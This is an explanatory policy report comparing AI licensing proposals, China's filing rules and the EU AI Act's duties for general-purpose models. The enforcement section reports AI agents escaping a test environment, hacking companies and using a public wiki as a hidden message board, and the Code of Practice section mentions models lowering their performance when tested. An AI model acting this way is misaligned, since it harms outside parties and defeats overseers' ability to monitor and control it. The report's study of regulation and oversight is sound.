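| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keeps it secure and unreleased, and considers deleting it |

If the regulator could only approve or reject the vaccine assistant, it would have to give up the vaccines or accept the danger. A licence with conditions can preserve part of the benefit if the safeguards work. The developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update.

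The regulator also needs to know who is training which models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting duties, audits, and protection for employees who disclose dangers. Governments could start enforcement with voluntary certification, then empower an authority to publicise breaches and impose fines, and finally require licences. A licence to release a model would be similar to approval for a medicine. A licence to develop one would depend on precautions such as protecting the model against theft and assessing risks before training. Similarly, American law already requires permission to test experimental aircraft, because the test itself can hurt people.

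The paper argued that licences were justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively. It shared the concern of Britain's ministers that premature rules would become fixed but, unlike them, treated this as a reason to invest in standards and tests straight away.

### Can a regulator judge the application?

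Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that a licensing body could make good decisions. They point out that crash tests work because they imitate common accidents. When a foundation model is released, nobody knows all the ways people will use it, so an examiner has no comparable set of accidents to imitate. For example, the LLM that drops "not" might pass a test on poetry but fail a test on discharge letters.

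American regulators have some experience of licensing AI. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use it, the first in 1995. But each device has a defined use, and even then updates are difficult to regulate. The FDA has begun to explore approving certain planned changes in advance, though not a move to a different setting or group of patients. Developers update foundation models frequently, and a licensing body would have to decide which updates need a new application.

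Supporters can reply that a licence need not certify a model as good for everything. An examiner can test whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon without considering how it handles discharge letters. This is a good reply, but it limits licensing to a few grave dangers and leaves errors such as a missing "not" in a discharge letter to someone else. Even for the grave dangers, Anderljung and colleagues admitted that tests were at an early stage and relied heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

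The agency would also need staff who could run the tests. Blumenthal, who supported a new agency, warned that without scientific expertise the companies "will run circles around 'em". *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in AI governance, adds that gaps in tools and talent could make regulation counterproductive. Guha and colleagues oppose a single AI "superregulator" partly for this reason, since at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI and know their own fields. That knowledge matters a great deal for regulating a medical device, but it seems less useful for judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

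### Models that never apply

A licensing body examines only the models that developers submit. Guha and colleagues expect developers to evade licensing, because the designs, software and data needed to train good models are widely available and small models keep catching up with larger ones. A compute threshold would miss some of these smaller models. Foreign developers could also serve American customers without a licence, and governments have found software so hard to stop at the border that they control exports of chips instead.

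Licensing may also target the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers on biological weapons. They suggested that inspecting laboratories willing to make dangerous pathogens might protect the public better than restricting LLMs. Their comparison covered early models, so it doesn't establish how much help later ones give. Governments could also do both, and Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

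Even if licensing cannot fully contain a dangerous model, it can give governments time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that others commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one or two years. If the leading developers must hold back a dangerous model, governments have roughly that long before copies appear. The delay helps only if governments use it, and an early theft or leak would shorten it.

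### Who gains from a licence

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hawley told the hearing that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade.

Licensing makes regulatory capture unusually valuable because whoever shapes the criteria helps decide who may compete. Capture can occur without corruption, as when an agency short of specialists asks the leading companies what good practice looks like and they describe what they already do. When Senator John Kennedy asked who would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations.

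Guha and colleagues draw on other licensed fields. Research links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations. In pharmaceuticals, an industry known for high barriers to entry, one study estimated the median cost of bringing a product to market at $1.141 billion. That figure overstates the burden of approval because it includes research costs, but few companies can afford to take part.

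Licensing could also make models less safe if only large developers could meet its requirements, because fewer independent researchers would be able to look for faults. In cybersecurity, outsiders find many of the faults. OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously scans open-source software, has identified more than 30,000 issues.

Supporters of licensing anticipated much of this. Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent advice, and a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they regulated. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules.

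These measures would reduce improper influence, but an exemption for small firms mainly helps those that stay small and does not remove the barrier to entry. Once a newcomer's model is good enough to compete with the leaders, the newcomer loses the exemption and has to apply for a licence under criteria that the leaders helped to write.

A rule is not wrong just because a company might profit from it, and OpenAI's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. Two years later, Altman stressed to another Senate committee that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulations (Fortune, 2025). He had also mentioned the danger of falling behind China in 2023, but he was then asking for a licensing agency too.

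### The cost of waiting for approval

Guha and colleagues point out that the FDA's review times may not suit frontier models. The median drug application took 2.8 years to review between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. Ten months is a large part of a foundation model's useful life. If updates also needed approval, fixes would be delayed too.

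Simple arithmetic shows when such a delay is worthwhile. Let T be the length of the review in months and B the value of the model's benefits per month. Let p be the chance that the model has a grave defect, d the chance that the review catches it, and H the harm it would cause. If the model would otherwise go on sale at once, the review is worth its delay when

p × d × H > T × B

Suppose a new model's benefits are worth £100 million a month and a review delays its release by six months, at a cost of £600 million. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster, and the review catches half of such defects, it saves £500 million on average, which is less than the delay costs. An equally thorough three-month review would be worthwhile, because the delay would cost only £300 million. But if the worst possible harm were £1 billion, either review would save only £500,000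 on average, which is why the case for licensing is confined to catastrophic risks. Nobody knows with any confidence how likely a new model is to cause a disaster or what share of defects a review would catch, so people who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about whether to require a licence.

Regulators could shorten the delay by examining a model while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 between training and release, according to Altman, so an official examination during that period might have added little delay. Regulators could also license the developer rather than each model, but they would then know less about each release.

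Guha and colleagues prefer measures that do not delay a release, chiefly a system for reporting harmful incidents, together with independent audits. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since an audit that officials must review before release works like a licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of their argument, adds that the agency and criteria for licensing could take "months, if not years" to establish. Incident reports would arrive sooner, but only after somebody has been harmed, which is too late for the disasters that licensing is meant to prevent.

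The American government has since moved away from licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, an executive order of June 2026 states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, although members of Congress proposed a licensing bill the same year.

### China's approval for public services

China's government acted sooner, mainly because it already controlled what people could publish online. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no LLM developer could meet. After a public consultation, the CAC and six other agencies issued a softer version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence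 Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

Whether a company needs approval depends on what it offers and to whom:

1. **Is the service open to the public in mainland China?** The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, and a company can use one internally, without filing.
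2. **Could the service influence public opinion or mobilise people?** If so, the provider needs a security assessment and a filing. The wording is broad enough to cover most public chatbots.
3. **Does the service run on someone else's model?** An integrator that simply connects its product to a model that has already been through the process can usually complete a shorter registration with the local office of the CAC.

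A provider that must file carries out the assessment itself or hires an assessor. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and an account that officials can use to try the service. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national body. In practice, a provider waits for the result before it opens the service to everyone, so filing involves more than notifying the regulator.

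The system therefore controls a different stage from the one that most worried Anderljung and colleagues. Under these rules, a Chinese developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing, but researchers also do not have to wait for official approval.

### Tests with pass marks

The American proposals left the content of the tests for later. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published precise numbers in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medical information. A developer must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per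 cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must then pass these checks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
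| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A model fails if it refuses more than 15 of the 300 acceptable questions, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions cover China's political system, history and culture, and subjects such as gender, age and health. Other countries could use the same method to stop models from needlessly refusing medical or legal questions. The Chinese system is still not permissive, because the authorities decide which political questions are acceptable and what counts as an acceptable answer.

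With exact pass marks, developers know what they have to achieve, which reduces the legal uncertainty that deters cautious firms. But pass marks also encourage developers to train models for the test, particularly since providers compile their own question banks. The marks mostly measure a model's output on forbidden subjects. TC260-003 urges providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these risks. The LLM that drops "not" would probably pass, unless one of the few questions on reliability exposed the error.

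### Growth under the filing system

The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. A year later the total was above 700. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and lawyers who prepare applications commonly estimate three to six months. Baidu, a Chinese search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. By then ChatGPT had been available elsewhere for nine months. The filing system cannot account for all of that wait, because the final rules did not exist for most of it.

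These figures show that an AI industry can grow even when models need approval before release. Newer companies could also compete with the established giants under China's system. DeepSeek, a young company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model in January 2025 that rivalled one of OpenAI's best.

But the comparison with the American proposals is limited. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and TC260-003 required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Chinese developers therefore faced less foreign competition while they waited for approval. The totals also leave out services that officials rejected and services that nobody tried to launch, so they cannot show how much larger the market would have been without the filing requirement. And because research and internal use are exempt from filing, China's growth is no evidence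 about the effects of requiring a licence to train models.

China's filing system also can't show whether licensing prevents catastrophes, because officials built it largely to control content. A high pass rate on questions about separatism or discrimination is almost no evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

China has built all this without a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. The national legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment took effect in January 2026 and added an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. As of late 2026, a comprehensive law was still only planned.

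## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has the kind of comprehensive AI law that China has put off. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one chapter sets binding duties for "providers", the companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union, wherever they are based. A provider has to document its model, inform the businesses that build on it and, if the model is among the most capable, test it and limit its dangers. It does not need official permission to release a model, which a licensing system would require. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

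### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, did not mention general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or medical devices. A model with many possible uses fitted none of these categories. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, national governments proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed going further by requiring every provider of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, check the training data and register the model.

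Spain, which was negotiating on behalf of the governments, then suggested heavier duties for only the most capable models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation models. In a joint paper they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and that the Union should not impose untested norms on models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do, where it fails and how its developer tested it. A developer that broke the code would face no penalty at first, but the Union could add sanctions later if breaches continued.

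This was close to the British argument that risk depends on use, but the governments also had companies to protect. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to catch up with much richer American rivals, and both wanted the Union to regulate products instead of models. The plan's weak point was that an integrator selling a high-risk medical tool would have had to meet the Act's requirements without being able to inspect the tool's main component, while that component's developer could ignore the code without penalty.

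After three days of talks in December 2023, the negotiators settled on two tiers of duties. Every provider has to document its models and respect copyright, and providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, secure them and reduce their risks. The negotiators kept codes of practice, but in a smaller role. A provider can follow an approved code to show that it complies, though the duties also apply to companies that never sign one.

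### Duties at each stage of the life cycle

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the supply chain. The European Commission's July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists such risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Articles 51 to 55 set out which models carry such a risk and what their providers must do.

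| Stage | Every provider | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Keep records of the data, methods, computation and energy used; respect copyright owners' refusals when collecting data | Notify the Commission; protect the model and its hardware against theft; assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Before release | Finish the technical documentation; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the Union if based elsewhere | Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and document the results |
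| Release and integration | Give integrators the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties | Keep assessing risks as new uses appear |
| After release | Keep the documentation up to date and hand it to the authorities on request | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that place it in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and this notification starts the upper-tier process. Developers book their chips months ahead, so they usually know before training ends. Britain's 2023 white paper suggested a similar reporting duty but left it for later.

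The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can reject this argument. It can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's test results, the size and quality of its training data and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

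The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the full technical documentation. Developers who integrate the model into their own systems receive a shorter version, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, although the provider may leave out trade secrets.

The copyright duty relies on an earlier EU law that lets companies copy online works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out. Providers need a policy for detecting and respecting opt-outs, and the Act's preamble applies this even to models trained outside Europe. The public summary lets copyright owners check this. On the Commission's template, a large provider names the top 10 per cent of the internet domains from which it collected data, ranked by the amount of content. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many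 providers had published only cursory information or none by August 2026.

These duties would help only a little with the LLM that drops "not". It has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. If its developer knows about the fault, the documentation for integrators should mention it. But the lower tier doesn't require the developer to run the test that would reveal the fault, or to report the hospital's faulty letters if it hears of them. A version with 400 billion parameters would fall in the upper tier, but its provider would mainly have to look for large-scale dangers, and an occasional missing word might not count as one. The EU's model rules therefore leave ordinary defects largely to the rules on products.

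The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came to market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an integrator that built on a model from 2024 may still be waiting for the model's documentation.

### Businesses that modify a model, and models with open weights

An integrator that retrains someone else's model can become a provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the integrator cannot find out that number, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. An integrator that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, the integrator also takes on the extra duties for such models.

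Suppose the company behind the lease tool trains the 70-billion-parameter LLM on another 100 million tokens of contracts. That takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6), or 4.2 × 10^19, operations. The threshold for this model is 2.1 × 10^24, which is 50,000 times as much. Ordinary integrators can therefore adapt models without fear of becoming providers, which removes much of the legal uncertainty. However, the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to the change's effect. A short retraining run can remove a model's refusals while staying far below the threshold.

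Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the rules. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical file or the documentation for integrators. If it is based outside the Union, it does not need a representative there either. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and share the model, so one that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

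The waiver assumes that anyone can examine an open model directly. A specialist laboratory can do this more easily than a small integrator, which may now receive less information about an open model than about a closed one. Weights do not show what data went into them, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk, which is sensible because the only useful precautions are those the provider takes before release.

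### The case for and against 10^25 operations

One clear advantage of using computation as a trigger is that a provider can estimate it before the model exists. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. If officials had to wait for either, they could not ask how the provider protects the model during training or what it plans to test.

The cost of computation also keeps small developers below the threshold, as CSET pointed out, but less reliably than it used to. The 5.6 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 operations cost about $11 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Hobbyists and university departments are unlikely to spend that much on one training run, but a well-funded start-up could, and newer chips will lower the price further.

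As computation gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold. When the negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above it will rise from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Some will come from the same few companies, and some will never be sold in Europe. Still, many will be years behind the frontier, even though the Act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

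Better training methods cause the opposite error. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that required 10^25 operations in 2023 would require about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, one twenty-seventh of the threshold. If the 2023 model's abilities justified an evaluation, a 2026 model with the same abilities should be evaluated too, but the presumption would not apply to it.

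The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes everything a provider does to improve a model before deployment, such as post-training and generating artificial training data. The 70-billion-parameter LLM uses about 7 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer. If the developer lets it reason for 50,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve much harder problems, but its training total and legal status don't change.

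A more basic problem than these technical ones is that computation is only weakly linked to risk. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in what their developers taught them, how well they refuse dangerous requests and who can use them. A model trained only on genetic sequences might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot, but this chapter does not cover it because it is not general-purpose.

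The drafters anticipated some of this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new Act, designate models below it and accept a provider's argument that a model above it is harmless. These corrections work better for harmless models above the threshold than for risky models below it. A provider above the threshold has a reason to seek an exemption, but a provider below it has no duty to notify anyone, so the AI Office has to find the model itself or hear about it from the Act's scientific advisers.

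One alternative is a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could plan for that number, but a provider could not be sure of its duties in advance, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold. The rule could also stop covering a model that can help someone attack a power grid, even though the model is no safer, because a rival had trained a larger one.

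A crude threshold is good enough for notification, which places very little burden on a provider. The evaluation and risk duties are much more burdensome, and would fit better if they came to depend more on what a model can do. The Act allows the Commission to move in that direction by adding benchmarks and other indicators, but the presumption is still based on computation alone.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

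In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the Act, and the Union adopted it in 2026. The main change was to delay the requirements for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as hiring and education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Industry did not yet have the technical standards it needed to meet the requirements.

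The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models and the date on which the Commission could begin to enforce them. It also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and AI systems that come from the same company as their underlying model, which would include a chatbot sold by the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other systems.

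Until the end of 2027, the Union will have binding rules for models, while most of its rules for high-risk uses will not yet apply. This is nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy asked for in 2023, which was binding rules for uses and voluntary codes for models. For the hospital's discharge letters, the LLM's developer already has to describe the model's limitations to the integrator. If the tool counts as a medical device, the integrator does not have to meet the Act's requirements for it until August 2028, although medical device law applies in the meantime.

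### From a request for information to a recall

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers. The Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before imposing such measures, the Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can make these legally binding. European competition law has long worked in a similar way.

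The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, gives officials unusually strong powers, on paper, to evaluate models. They can ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure on which the model runs, and can have every level of access that the provider's employees have. They can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, so that it cannot work out which dangers they are testing for. An outside evaluator must be independent of the provider, and the Commission checks its contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. Because the field has few experts, this may rule out some of the best qualified.

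The same rules let the Commission act before an investigation begins. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The Union's system is therefore closer to licensing than its two tiers suggest. A provider may release a model without asking permission, but the Commission can stop it if officials learn of the danger in time. Such an order would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

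The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is proportionally heaviest for small providers, although the Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that a company can therefore be fined for how it handles an inquiry, even if its models meet every other requirement.

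### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the Union's 2027 budget. Most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

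A staff of 38 could probably follow the two models that the Commission had in mind in 2023, and perhaps the 30 there were in April 2025. If the forecast for 2028 is right, there would be roughly three to eight models per person, each with its own updates and risk reports. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should work on general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of providers with the most capable models. That would mean setting aside many of the models above the threshold.

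The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who may send it formal alerts about systemic risks. It has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for integrators who believe that a model's provider has broken the rules. The integrator that built the hospital tool could use the second channel to complain about the developer, even though it could not see the developer's test results.

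Even with outside help, the Office still depends on what providers report. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026). They want the Union to be able to check claims about computation and test results for itself. Claims about computation should be easier to check, since a training run leaves records of chips and electricity. Officials have to test a model at least as well as the company did to check a claim that it cannot help with a cyberattack.

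### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission gained its powers during a series of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, before it could compel them to disclose anything.

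| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says publicly that the Commission can recall models |
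| 9 October | News breaks that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic; the Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| By 24 November | The Commission has asked both companies for further details of the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both |

In response to the August requests, providers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission sends another request and can fine the company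 if it ignores that one too.

Most of this was routine supervision. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges with a provider, and uses its formal powers when these fail. The informal route seems to have failed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

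The wiki case exposed a practical weakness in the duty to report incidents. The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the agents weeks before the company confirmed the story on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's incident report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported in time.

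The larger dispute is whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and both companies were running tests when their models escaped. Lawyers quoted in October therefore doubted that the Commission could act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and the models were not intended to attack Hugging Face.

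The Commission also has a reasonable case. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines start a model's life cycle at the beginning of its main training run. A model already on sale also does not obviously lose its legal status when its developer runs another test on it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, examined the closely related question of whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. It set out several readings under which the Act does apply, along with the objections to them. The drafters gave providers duties during development but also exempted development from the Act, and no court has yet decided how the two fit together.

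A narrow reading would protect ordinary research, which is the purpose of the exemption. Laboratories need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they may do so less often if every failed test can lead to a fine. But the Commission would then have no authority over a laboratory accident until the model went on sale, even if the accident harmed a company in Europe. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a compromise in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The provider would then be held responsible for poor precautions rather than for running the test.

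By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine and had not ordered any provider to change or withdraw a model. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. This is not especially slow compared with the Digital Services Act, the Union's law for online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case within months of that law's main duties taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. Fining a company may be politically harder this time. When the Commission announced an €890 million penalty for Google under another digital law in 2026, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies.

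Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would then have to send the companies its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to respond, so a fine before 2027 is very unlikely.

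## Standards, codes and audits: how compliance is checked

The AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #59*). This gives the Commission little basis for deciding whether a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has assessed a risk badly, and developers cannot be sure that they comply. The missing detail has to come from technical standards, a code of practice and outside checks.

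### Why the law stays vague

Lawmakers deliberately leave testing methods out of the law, because the methods change within months and few members of a parliament know how to measure a model's hacking skills. The law states the result it requires, and specialists write the method into a technical standard that they can revise without amending the law. The drawback is that some of the questions left to specialists, such as how much risk is acceptable, are political as well as technical.

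In the European Union, a harmonised standard sets out a method for complying with a law. The Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for particular articles of the law. Their members are national standards organisations, which send experts to a drafting committee. The Commission then checks whether the finished text reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to the standard in the Union's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the law unless they can show otherwise. A company may use its own method instead, but it must then prove that this method satisfies the law.

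In its formal request for the AI Act standards, the European Commission limits this presumption of conformity to the legal requirements that each standard covers. For example, if the maker of a hiring tool follows a standard on record-keeping, it gains no presumption that its training data meets the Act's quality requirements.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to design, check and correct its products. It mainly helps makers of high-risk systems, whose duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models still have no harmonised standard, and the Act lets them rely on a code of practice until they do.

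### One risk under the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in nine months, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties for models began. It has short chapters on transparency and copyright for every provider, and a much longer one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter, which has ten commitments.

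Suppose the developer of the LLM with 400 billion parameters signs the Code. It first writes a framework for managing risk and finalizes it at least two weeks before release. It must then consider four risks, whatever it thinks of its model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For cyberattacks, it writes scenarios, such as a small criminal gang using the model to find an unknown flaw in an electricity company's software and cut off the power.

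To analyse the risk, the developer gathers facts that do not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. It then tests the model with at least the tools and further training that the gang could give it. The developer must also guard against the possibility that the model lowers its own performance when it detects a test. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most of these evaluations. Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in figures or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

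Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its framework must define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. For example, the developer might put a model that finds known flaws in tier 1, one that can break into a small office network in tier 2, and one that can break into a well-defended power company in tier 3. It might then decide not to release a tier 3 model without strong safeguards. The developer must also add a safety margin. If the model never took over the practice power company in 20 attempts but often completed most of the steps, a sensible margin would place it in tier 3 anyway, because users may find better methods after release.

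Developers decide for themselves which risk tier is unacceptable. CSET considers it critical that providers set their limits in advance so that they cannot adjust them to suit a release. Setting limits in advance only partly prevents this, because a signatory may revise its framework if it records the reasons and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days. A company under commercial pressure could still loosen its limits a month before a launch, but officials would know that it had done so.

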